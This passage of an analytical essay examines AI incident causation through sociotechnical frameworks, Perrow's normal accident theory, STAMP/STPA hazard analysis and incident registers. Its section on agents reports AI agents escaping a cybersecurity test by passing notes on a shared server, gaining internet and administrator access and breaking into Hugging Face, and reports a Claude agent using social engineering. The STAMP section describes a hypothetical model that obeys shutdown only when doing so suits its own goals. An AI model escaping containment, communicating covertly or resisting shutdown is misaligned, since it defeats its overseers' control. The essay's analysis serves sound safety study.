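Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators rarely attribute such cases to a technological malfunction. Four cases picked to fit three definitions can't establish that. In both crashes, a better detector might have prevented the death, so the model's error also passes the counterfactual test. Watson could equally be an example of a product that did not work. The cases better support the narrower point that a safety mechanism can be technically sound and still fail because nobody uses it as its designers assumed.

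### Where vulnerabilities arise

Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, tried to map these weaknesses more systematically. They collected 24 vulnerabilities from research on machine learning and on system safety. A vulnerability here means a shortcoming in a machine-learning application or its setting that could lead to a hazard. They sorted the vulnerabilities into eight overlapping dimensions, which they examined in interviews about two bank projects, one for detecting financial crime and one for email marketing.

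| Dimension | How a hazard can arise |
|---|---|
| Misspecification | People disagree about what the system should do, or set the wrong requirements |
| Bias and error | The model gives wrong outputs, perhaps more often for some groups |
| Interpretation | Staff misunderstand an output or rely on it too much |
| Performative behaviour | People change their conduct to influence the model's output |
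| Adaptation | Users work in ways the developers did not foresee |
| Dynamic change | Conditions, regulations or priorities change after release |
| Downstream impact | Other departments act on a decision that contains an error |
| Accountability | Nobody is clearly responsible for part of the system |

The dimensions overlap because a single incident often involves more than one. If a model wrongly flags a customer and an employee fails to notice, error and misinterpretation both contribute. Routine software updates are another example. Many companies test each new version of a model automatically and release it if it passes. The tests check the model's technical performance but not whether staff still understand its output. If the same score means something slightly different in the new version, staff may make worse decisions even though the model is more accurate.

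Only bias and error mainly concern the model's own output, but Dobbe and Wolters did not measure how much harm comes from each dimension. They carried out the study in 2021 and 2022, before the spread of generative AI, and did not test the guidelines they drew from it. They also left out leadership culture, political motives and the conditions for effective oversight. The strong sociotechnical position relies heavily on these factors, so the map supports it less than its length might suggest.

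### The objection that context explains everything

Critics can reply that "context" is too flexible to explain anything. An analyst can blame excessive trust in machines when a judge follows a bad risk score, and professional resistance when the judge ignores a good one. An explanation that fits every outcome can't be proven wrong, and it doesn't help anyone decide what to change first. Even *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which favours evaluating AI systems in the settings where they are used, acknowledges that AI researchers often use the word "sociotechnical" in a diluted sense.

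Selbst and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They agreed that including every person and institution would remove the benefits of abstraction, and proposed drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element. Analysts should say which elements they included. This makes the analysis manageable, but an analyst could still pick the social element that suits a preferred conclusion.

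A better answer is to name the conditions under which a problem should appear. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) did this through fieldwork on a machine-learning tool in a preventive care programme. The researchers identified several problems and the conditions that helped to produce them, then refined their account against other long-term studies and in design workshops. They worked from a theory that gives neither people nor technology priority in advance. (Nancy Leveson's accident model offers another discipline, because it directs investigators to specific controls that were missing or inadequate.)

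Such a claim could be proved wrong in the case of the risk score. Suppose an analyst says that racial disparity in detention comes from the way judges depart from the scores. The disparity should then shrink if judges follow the scores exactly. If it stays the same, the explanation is wrong and the analyst should look at the model or its data. "The culture of the courts caused it" can't be checked this way unless someone specifies what the culture made people do. The objection therefore applies only to vague appeals to context. It also counts against the strong sociotechnical position, because the claim that relations generally matter more than models is much harder to test than a claim about one court.

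### Agents that act on their own initiative

The phishing argument depends on a person hiding a harmful purpose from the model. No one gave such a purpose to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models used unauthorized channels to communicate, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and gained internet access during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI described these actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Breaking into an outside company's computers is harmful in almost any setting, and an observer can recognize the harm without knowing any hidden facts about a user.

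The three incidents examined in IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) involved OpenAI and Anthropic models, adding to the evidence that such failures recur across developers. In one, an agent running Anthropic's Claude used social engineering (manipulating people to gain access or information) during tests that AISI had permitted.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the research organization AI Now Institute, gives the strongest form of the organizational reply. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she denies that the models have autonomy or intent and says basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. There is good evidence for the second claim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company missed or failed to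 act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

The *New Indian Express* opinion column *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* describes one of these signs. During an earlier training run, agents discovered they could leave each other notes on an internal server. They gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six, and staff noticed only when the agents crashed the server. The column attributes the weak containment to competition and investors' expectations, which make a company that slows down look imprudent. It adds that AISI's time for testing models before release has reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days. Competition may well have contributed, but the unwatched server is the more useful explanation because we can say what OpenAI would have done differently and what would then have happened.

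Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since taken a position between Khlaaf's and that of researchers who see the incidents mainly as alignment failures. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they agree with security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the break-in, but they do not think old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want more spending on AI control (security measures that restrict and monitor agents) and expect an extra dollar spent there to achieve more than one spent on alignment. They also call for organizational standards, because companies did not adopt the control techniques available to them.

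They also list errors in their earlier framework, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Both corrections strengthen the organizational explanation. But they also admit underestimating how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and that correction concerns the models. A barrier that contains one generation of agents may not contain the next, even if the company's procedures stay the same.

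Safety engineers have terms that allow for both kinds of explanation. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for concerns that go beyond any particular application, such as a model's ability to evade human control, and "downstream" for the safety of a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads in certain weather. The Hugging Face incident involves both, because the setting that failed was the developer's own test environment.

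Proper isolation would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but agents that stayed within their task would have done no damage even behind the same weak barriers. The incident therefore does not support the strong sociotechnical position, but it does support the moderate one, because OpenAI could have isolated the tests without first knowing how to train its models to stay within their task.

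## Normal accident theory and its application to AI

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them, because small failures combine in ways nobody expected. His argument gives reason to doubt that engineers can always foresee how an isolated test environment might fail, which they must do for the isolation to protect outsiders. Perrow traced such accidents to the structure of the system, so his theory doesn't fit neatly with explanations that blame a defective model or a badly run organization.

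### Complexity and coupling

Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he attributes the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Over half of the reactor core melted, and Perrow thought all of it could have if someone who arrived about two hours later had not seen what was wrong.

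Two properties make a system prone to accidents like this. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in unfamiliar or hidden ways. A chemical plant can use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault can affect a stage that should already be finished. An assembly line is "linear" because a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

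A tightly coupled system has little slack. Operators can't delay or reorder its steps, and they have few substitutes when something fails. A university is loosely coupled because it can find another teacher when one is absent. Perrow placed systems on a grid according to their coupling and interactive complexity.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
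| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, multi-purpose government agencies |

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are the most vulnerable. Complexity allows failures to interact unexpectedly, and tight coupling allows the damage to spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called the result a system accident, or a normal accident. He called it normal because the risk is inherent in the system, though he thought such accidents were rare.

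Perrow considered component failure accidents "vastly more frequent" and generally preventable. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, they differ from system accidents in whether the designers anticipated how the failures would interact. Perrow did not count the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or Exxon Valdez disasters as system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in all of them.

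Safeguards added to prevent accidents can also cause them, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, partially melting the core. Backups can also encourage people to take greater risks. Perrow therefore wanted society to abandon or shrink some of the technologies that could kill hundreds of people at once, and to redesign others to be simpler and have more slack.

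### High-reliability organizations

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, was more optimistic. Its research began in the mid-1980s, according to Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. The group studied American air traffic control, flight operations on nuclear aircraft carriers, and Pacific Gas and Electric's electricity grid, including the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, according to Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*. These organizations ran hazardous technologies far more reliably than existing organizational theories predicted. The researchers credited factors such as constant training, learning from near misses, and agreement among leaders and staff that safety mattered as much as performance.

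Perrow and the high-reliability theorists disagreed most clearly about who should make decisions. Perrow thought tight coupling required central control, because responses must be fast and only senior staff can see the whole system. But he also thought complexity required local control, because only the operators closest to a small failure can understand it. He doubted that an organization could have both. The high-reliability theorists replied that it could centralize its goals and culture while leaving many decisions to junior staff. On an aircraft carrier, for instance, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

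Perrow cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found high-reliability theory inadequate. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object that the Berkeley group studied the wrong systems for testing Perrow's theory. Air traffic control is safe largely because controllers keep aircraft well apart and divide the airspace into sectors. A carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. The Berkeley researchers had themselves written that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is hard to reconcile with interactive complexity. The objection is less convincing for Diablo Canyon, since nuclear plants were Perrow's leading example. However, a good record at one plant is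 weak evidence against a theory that predicts accidents will be rare.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an attempt by Samir Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile normal accident theory with high-reliability theory by considering how organizations change over time. At first, well-trained staff follow the procedures and manage the risks. As years pass without an accident, they take shortcuts and gradually depart from the written rules. When an emergency then requires close coordination, they no longer know how to provide it, and a normal accident follows. High-reliability theory explains how an organization can delay the accident. In practice, a long enough delay may be as good as prevention, because the system may go out of service first. Safety programmes inside AI companies could be worthwhile for the same reason, even if Perrow was right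 that such accidents are inevitable.

### Three applications to AI

*Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* (Maas, 2018) argued that many AI applications are both complex and tightly coupled. Machine-learning models are opaque, so operators may be unable to tell whether an error came from a faulty sensor, the training data or a deliberate attack. They may also fail to recognize near misses that could serve as warnings. In financial trading, cyber operations and war, AI systems may also act too fast for a person to stop them.

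Maas applied Perrow's warning about safeguards to AI, arguing that monitoring software and automatic shut-offs can fail unnoticed and that people may trust them too much. In his example from the 2003 Gulf War, faulty identification systems led semi-autonomous air defences to shoot down friendly aircraft. Human operators were nominally in control but could approve a wrong action out of habit. Maas therefore warned regulators against relying only on human supervision.

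He allowed for exceptions. A biased sentencing tool can do serious harm, but courts act slowly enough for someone to notice a pattern of errors. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety and may be willing to share lessons. He worried most about competitive settings, where speed is an advantage and rivals have reasons to keep their failures secret. He suggested remedies that he called largely speculative, including limits on a system's speed or autonomy outside its intended setting and greater variety in the AI systems that organizations use. Variety would also limit how far one developer's flaw could spread.

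Williams and Yampolskiy turned the theory into a scoring method for use before an accident. An analyst rates the coupling around an AI component as low, medium or high, and its interactions as linear, moderate or complex. A table converts the two ratings into a risk of system accidents, from low to catastrophic. The analyst separately estimates the possible damage and asks whether a person could notice a problem and correct it in time.

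They tried the method on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016. Tay scored high on both coupling and complexity, so they rated its risk of a system accident as "catastrophic", but they rated the potential damage to others as low. They recommended that a person check each message before Tay posted it. But the incident was arguably not a system accident in Perrow's sense if that simple precaution would have prevented it. The method was also weak at predicting harm. They estimated a maximum loss of a few hundred dollars for a robot vacuum cleaner, then added a footnote saying that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed help from paramedics.

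In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) classed the AI of their time as complex but loosely coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected future systems to be both complex and tightly coupled, and thought it "only a matter of time" before a normal accident occurred. Machine translation had already become more complex when a single neural network replaced a series of separate steps. Engineers used to check the output of each step and could catch an error before it spread.

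Bianchi and colleagues also added two properties to Perrow's. Availability matters because anyone can obtain AI models, whereas few organizations can build a nuclear reactor. Incompleteness means that models are accurate only up to a point and may fail in unfamiliar conditions. They illustrated the framework with a proposal to combine self-driving cars with language models. If the language model could operate the brakes or steering, its language errors could cause driving errors. Asking the user to confirm each operation would loosen that coupling but would be of little use in an emergency.

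### Evidence from 150 incidents

Since 2023, developers have connected more models to search engines, software tools and other models. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incidents in such systems. A typical system has a retriever that finds documents, a language model that writes an answer from them, tools the model can use, and an orchestrator that coordinates the work. Of the incident reports, 97 came from 12 open-source projects and 53 from anonymized company records covering 2024 and 2025.

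The 23 failure modes identified fall into five categories. Retrieval failures accounted for 25 per cent of incidents, generation failures for 21 per cent, and tool and orchestration failures for 19 per cent each. The remaining 16 per cent were integration failures, in which, for example, components handled the same data in different formats.

The study is useful for describing interaction failures, but these figures can't show what share of AI incidents began at a boundary between components, because Paul and Nandy assigned every failure mode to a boundary. They also included only incidents that involved at least two interacting AI components and had a documented root cause analysis, so a chatbot that invented a fact on its own could not qualify. They did not examine organizational failures, such as having too few staff on call. The sample included few companies, and most of the open-source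 reports came from the users and developers of two popular frameworks.

Some of its findings do fit Perrow's theory. In 34 per cent of incidents, a failure in one component grew as it spread to others. Ten incidents involved a slow tool that held up the rest of the system, and in eight of these the system's output fell by 60 to 80 per cent within minutes. That is tight coupling. But engineers have long known that a slow component can hold up everything waiting for it, so many of these incidents may be what Perrow calls component failure accidents.

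Silent failures, which made up 51 per cent of incidents, fit the theory's account of interactive complexity but not its account of tight coupling. In one company, a scheduled job changed the model used to index documents but not the matching model used to interpret searches. The retriever kept returning documents, most of them irrelevant, and the language model turned them into fluent answers. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later. Every component appeared to be working, much as correct instruments had misled the operators at Three Mile Island. There was plenty of time to intervene, but such slack is of little help when nobody knows that anything is wrong. Silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

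Paul and Nandy also tested safeguards by causing faults in a six-component system. A "circuit breaker", which cuts off a component after repeated errors, reduced the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Giving each component its own share of memory and other resources reduced the proportion of requests affected from 78 to 28 per cent. These results show that a safeguard can do more good than harm when it loosens coupling, as Perrow recommended. The experiment was not a test of his warning about unexpected interactions, because the researchers chose the faults in advance.

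### Objections to the theory

Dulac and colleagues consider Perrow too pessimistic. They accept his criticism of backups but say he considers no other engineering remedies, such as removing a hazard, simplifying a design or adding interlocks that block dangerous actions. They prefer STAMP, Leveson's model of accidents as failures of control. Their description of Perrow is somewhat unfair, since he did recommend simpler and more loosely coupled designs. He and his critics disagree more about how often companies will accept the loss of efficiency that such designs bring.

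A more serious difficulty is measuring the theory's concepts, which Hopkins calls ill-defined in *The limits of normal accident theory*. Applications to AI support his criticism because they use different criteria for coupling. Maas treats it mainly as a matter of speed and networks, Bianchi and colleagues look at whether one model feeds another, and Williams and Yampolskiy rated Tay's coupling as high because people on social networks are closely connected. The same system could therefore get three different ratings. Even famous accidents are hard to classify. Bianchi and colleagues present Chernobyl as a confirmation of the theory, but Perrow did not think it was a system accident.

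Williams and Yampolskiy admit that judgements of complexity are subjective, and defend coarse categories by arguing that finer ones would be arbitrary. Perrow said that complexity and coupling can be measured, and cited Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker, who measured both in the petroleum industry and found support for the theory. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI by comparing accident rates in systems that score high and low on these properties.

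The theory also predicts that accidents will happen, but not which ones or when. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no accident-free record can rule out a future normal accident. An analyst can also determine whether an accident counts as normal by choosing where to draw the system's boundary. If the analyst treats a language model as a single component, an invented fact is a component failure. The same error could be a system accident if each of the 175 billion parameters that Bianchi and colleagues mention for GPT-3 counts as a part. "The model was defective" and "the system was too complex" can therefore describe the same event.

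A defender can reply that the theory is meant to compare kinds of systems, not to forecast particular accidents. Maas says analysts can still identify the conditions in which AI is more prone to accidents, and Bianchi and colleagues use the theory to choose safer designs. Evidence can also count against claims about a particular system. When widely feared computer failures at the start of 2000 stayed isolated, Perrow gave much of the credit to earlier repairs, but he conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. The claim that an accident is "only a matter of time" is harder to defend, because without a date or a rate, no observation could disprove it.

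Many AI incidents are plain component failures. Bianchi and colleagues themselves mention a translation system that rendered "Good morning" as "Attack them", which led to the arrest of an innocent man. The wrong translation and the decision to trust it are enough to explain that case, without any hidden interaction. Hopkins argues that normal accident theory covers only a very small category of accidents in any industry. Perrow agreed that system accidents were rare but thought they deserved attention because they could be catastrophic even in a well-run organization. Maas adds that familiar cases, such as malfunctioning chatbots, are poor guides to what could happen when opaque systems are connected in networks.

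The Hugging Face break-in was an avoidable accident by the standard Perrow applied to Chernobyl, because OpenAI neglected warnings and precautions. It still resembled a normal accident, since many agents interacted in ways that nobody had planned. Perrow's remedy might have helped, because agents without a shared server would have had fewer ways to pass on what they had learned.

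## Accidents as failures of control

Perrow doubted that extra safeguards make a complex system safer. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains that the engineer Nancy Leveson thinks added controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats accidents as the result of inadequate control over how a system behaves, whether in the software, the company that runs it or the government that regulates the company.

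### Constraints, feedback and process models

Leveson considers safety an emergent property, meaning it depends on how the parts of a system interact, so testing each part alone can't establish it. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways on the 737 MAX, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed.

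In STAMP, a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. An automated car is in a hazardous state when it is going too fast to stop for someone who steps into the road. Its designers can control the car's speed but not who steps out, so they turn the hazard into a safety constraint, such as a rule that the car must always be able to stop within the distance it can see.

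A control structure is meant to enforce such constraints. It is a hierarchy that can run from a regulator through a company's managers and operators down to a machine. Each level influences the one below through control actions, such as laws, work rules or commands to brake, and learns what is happening there through feedback, such as inspection reports or sensor readings.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things any controller needs, whether it is a person, an organization or a program. It must have a goal that includes the safety constraints, be able to affect the process it controls, be able to observe the state of that process, and have a model of how the process works. Accidents often happen when this process model doesn't match reality. The principal at Kenwood, for example, called the school resource officer about an alert she mistakenly believed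 was still active.

Dobbe applies the four conditions to a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. The authorities' risk-scoring system did affect families, some of whom lost their homes. But it relied on illegitimate information about them, had no safeguards against false accusations, and did not account for how an accusation would affect a household. A more accurate score would have fixed only some of these problems.

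Leveson also objects to explaining accidents as chains of events that lead back to a root cause. In her view, investigators who do this tend to stop at a technical fault or an operator's mistake and miss the conditions that made it likely.

### Finding hazards before an accident

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses STAMP to find hazards in advance. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent, which hazards could cause them, and where the system's boundary lies. They then draw the control structure, showing the control actions and feedback between its parts. Next, they consider how each control action could be unsafe. Finally, they write "loss scenarios" that explain why an unsafe action might occur or why a correct command might not be carried out. They use these scenarios to set safety requirements, and repeat the steps as the system changes.

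A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which braking in an automated car can illustrate.

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not acting when action is needed | The software does not brake for a pedestrian |
| Acting when action is hazardous | The software brakes hard for a plastic bag, and the car behind hits it |
| Acting at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The software brakes too late to stop |
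| Acting for too long or too short a time | The software releases the brakes before the pedestrian has crossed |

Going through all four helps analysts notice when fixing one creates another. An engineer can prevent needless stops by making the software slower to brake, but the car may then brake too late to avoid hitting a real pedestrian. The loss scenarios for late braking could include a dirty sensor, a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, or a deadline that left no time for testing.

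STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of these scenarios is. According to Kroll and colleagues, Leveson thinks such probabilities are unknowable in complex systems. Omitting them avoids false precision, but analysts then have no numbers to help them decide which scenarios deserve money and attention.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

After an accident, investigators can use the same kind of diagram in Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST). They examine what each controller was supposed to do, what it did, and what information it had at the time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that researchers have applied CAST to the 737 MAX crashes, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis. The NTSB's findings on the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe in March 2018 contain enough detail for a similar analysis.

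The driving software had to predict the movements of people and vehicles near the car. It detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it ignored her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In STAMP's terms, the software had an inadequate process model, partly because of a missing requirement. Dobbe quotes Leveson's judgement that nearly all serious accidents involving software over two decades came from flawed requirements, not coding errors.

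The software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off, as it always was when Uber's software controlled the car. These choices reduced the risk of needless braking but increased the risk of braking too late, and Uber relied on the human operator to intervene when the software didn't brake in time.

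The operator was looking at her phone, and the software gave her no warning until a fifth of a second before impact. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues argue that people are generally ineffective as backups for automation, because those who aren't actively in control become complacent and lose track of what is happening. After many uneventful trips, an operator may come to believe that the car can manage without her. This helps explain the lapse, but she may still have been able to watch the road.

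Uber's managers controlled the operator's work through training, rules and staffing. Some months earlier, they had cut the operators in each car from two to one, so nobody else was there to notice the phone. Recordings of the operators gave managers feedback, but they seldom used it. The test division also had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

The state of Arizona was at the top of the control structure and had encouraged companies to test automated cars on its roads. It could order a company to stop testing, and did so after the crash. But it did not require companies to submit a safety plan for review before testing, so it had little information about how Uber was managing the risks.

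The NTSB's statement of probable cause covers most of these levels, but it lists the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings only as contributing factors. Those failings were inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against complacency. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the state transportation department's insufficient oversight. A CAST analysis would not single out a probable cause, and it would also need to explain why the operator was distracted.

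The two accounts differ most on the software. The NTSB's report describes the misclassification and the suppressed braking in detail, but its statement of probable cause mentions neither, except perhaps as results of inadequate risk assessment. Someone who favours the model-defect explanation could reasonably object, because software that correctly predicted the woman's path would have had several seconds to brake, even with the operator looking at her phone. CAST makes the software's error more prominent by treating the software as a controller in its own right.

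A CAST analysis of these findings is not independent evidence for a sociotechnical explanation, because its users expect to find inadequate control at several levels. But it does produce specific claims that evidence could contradict. For example, if two operators in Uber's cars had reacted to hazards no better than one, it would be hard to argue that the staffing cut contributed to the death.

### Trials on AI systems

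Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three AI systems. The first was a simple statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The second was a program, under development in Canada, that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient and adjusts the doses itself. The third was a type of image generator that artists use to plan videos.

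The four steps worked for all three, but the researchers had to adapt them. They broadened "loss" to include harms such as reduced privacy or creativity, which engineers analysing a power plant might not consider. They also found that an AI component's place in the control structure could change. The sepsis warning is feedback for doctors' decisions when they are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the model is in effect controlling them. Finally, they added loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities change faster than its safeguards because of retraining, an update or a new use.

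For the sepsis warning, the researchers found that a doctor might misunderstand an alert and misdiagnose a baby. Testing the model alone could show acceptable accuracy and miss this hazard. The study is weaker evidence that STPA finds more hazards than other methods, because the researchers did not apply another method to the same systems. The lead researcher carried out the analyses, then checked the hazards against published research and with experts. None of the three systems was an AI agent of the kind that broke into Hugging Face.

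Mylius applied STPA to an agent of that general kind, one that does research inside an AI company and might leak confidential code. He started from a published sketch of a "safety case" for the agent, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. He listed 18 hazards, examined one in depth, and selected four unsafe control actions to explain further. Some of the causes he identified were technical, such as a safeguard that does not work as its designers assume. Others were human or organizational. In one scenario, a security team detects a problem but lacks the authority to stop the work while managers press for results.

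Mylius concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. However, he compared it with a sketch that was not meant to be complete, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The company in his example is also hypothetical, and he recommends a trial on a real system, using information from its developers. The best evidence he cites on the effort required comes from Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That result is encouraging, but it concerns online services, not the behaviour of AI models.

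*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to classify ways people might lose control of an AI system. It examines how traits of an AI could disrupt each part of a simple arrangement in which a person controls a process containing the AI. Suppose a model has different goals from those its designers intended, and obeys a shutdown command only when doing so doesn't interfere with its own goals. If shutdown would interfere, the controller can send the correct command and it will have no effect. The controller's process model is also wrong, because it assumes the AI will comply.

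Speed can cause a similar failure in a well-behaved system. If an AI acts much faster than a person can respond, the controller has to predict its behaviour instead of reacting to it, and may predict it badly. Barrett and colleagues tested their list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found the list straightforward to apply, but they don't claim that it is complete or better than other approaches. They also leave open whether the list could work for AI far more capable than people.

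Kroll and colleagues favour using STAMP on AI but think it is still unclear how well the method transfers. Engineers can usually specify what a valve or a conventional program should do, but developers train a model on examples and may discover some of its behaviour only afterwards, so its possible actions are harder to list. Before the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, OpenAI's agents left each other notes on an internal server, a connection that a diagram of the intended design might not have shown. A careful analyst could still have asked what else the server allowed the agents to do, and Mylius does consider an agent that misuses resources it has permission to use.

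### The analyst's choices

STAMP can accommodate a misaligned model as easily as a negligent manager, so it allows both technical and sociotechnical explanations. Barrett and colleagues list misalignment among the main causes, but leave the managers and regulators above the human controller outside their analysis, apart from noting how these affect safety constraints. Kroll and colleagues start from the same accident model, but they group alignment with other improvements to components and argue that safety depends on the organizations and incentives around those components.

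The choice of boundary can produce such differences even when analysts agree on the facts. Dobbe recommends including conditions over which a system's designers have some control. Rismani and colleagues found that developers had little control over what their models learned internally, so they drew their boundaries around the processes of building and using the models. This is sensible for prevention, because a company can't act on a factor that nobody can influence. But when the aim is to explain what caused an accident, this choice can understate the role of a model trait because nobody knows how to change it. STPA is therefore better suited to the moderate sociotechnical position, which concerns where to intervene, than to the strong claim that organizational factors matter more.

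An investigator's access also affects what they find. Rismani and colleagues chose their cases partly because they could work closely with developers. They met two researchers monthly for eight months about the insulin system, and held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants about the image generator. An outsider who can test a company's chatbot but can't question its managers will probably find more faults in the model than in the management. An investigator could find more faults in the management if they have the company's emails but no access to the model.

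Even with full access, analysts must decide whose losses count. They also have to describe relationships as control and feedback, and Rismani and colleagues say this can miss the ways people collaborate or influence each other. Dobbe warns that these methods will always "redraw, solidify, and impose power relationships", and he wants vulnerable people to have a say in designing the controls. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds study the same system and compare their lists. That would show how much the results depend on the analyst, although people who share an assumption could still leave out the same things.

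### Mistaking the analysis for safety

An STPA can produce dozens of diagrams and tables, and Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed an analysis is, the more likely people are to treat passing it as proof that the system is safe. The analysis can only cover hazards within the boundary the analysts drew and the assumptions they made. A period without accidents can't prove that the analysis was adequate, because a later accident could still show that it wasn't.

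Mylius draws on the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the review found that preparing it had become a paperwork exercise for people who already assumed the Nimrod was safe. To avoid this, Mylius recommends concentrating on the most serious losses and using the results directly in decisions. This would reduce unnecessary paperwork, but an analyst who is confident that a system is safe could still concentrate on the wrong losses.

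An analysis that starts out correct can also be wrong a year later. Barrett and colleagues note that controls often weaken as organizations become complacent, and that people's understanding of a system can become outdated as the system changes. They recommend regular audits and a safety review whenever there is a significant change. If a developer updates a model every few weeks, that could mean repeating parts of the analysis almost continuously.

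Someone must also have the authority to act on the findings. Kroll and colleagues cite large internet companies, where engineers and managers agree in advance how much service failure they will accept. If failures exceed this "error budget", the company delays new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can often override the rule, but must then explain the decision in a written review. This works partly because outages cost these companies money. Kroll and colleagues think regulation may have to provide the incentive where companies have no similar financial reason to prevent unsafe AI.

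## What incident databases can and cannot show about causes

An in-depth analysis usually covers one accident, and its results depend partly on the analyst. Several researchers have instead used public registers of AI incidents to count causes across thousands of cases and find out whether models or organizations are more to blame. Most of their counts support sociotechnical explanations, but the counts depend heavily on which events enter the registers and how researchers define their categories.

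### How the registers collect cases

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public, most of them news articles, and groups those about the same event into one incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents as of March 2026. By September the incident numbers on the database's front page had reached 1,697, but these are identifiers and don't give the total number of incidents.

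The OECD's monitor uses software to find and group news reports. It grew by about 330 incident reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The reasons for listing an event can also come from an AI. In an entry on people who cheated in exams with AI-equipped smart glasses, the OECD states that AI generated the explanation of why this counts as an incident.

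In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined both registers with the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced collection of AI incidents and controversies. After removing duplicates and checking the OECD's reports for actual harm, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, including 6,129 from the OECD monitor. Because all three registers rely on media coverage, they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking companies.

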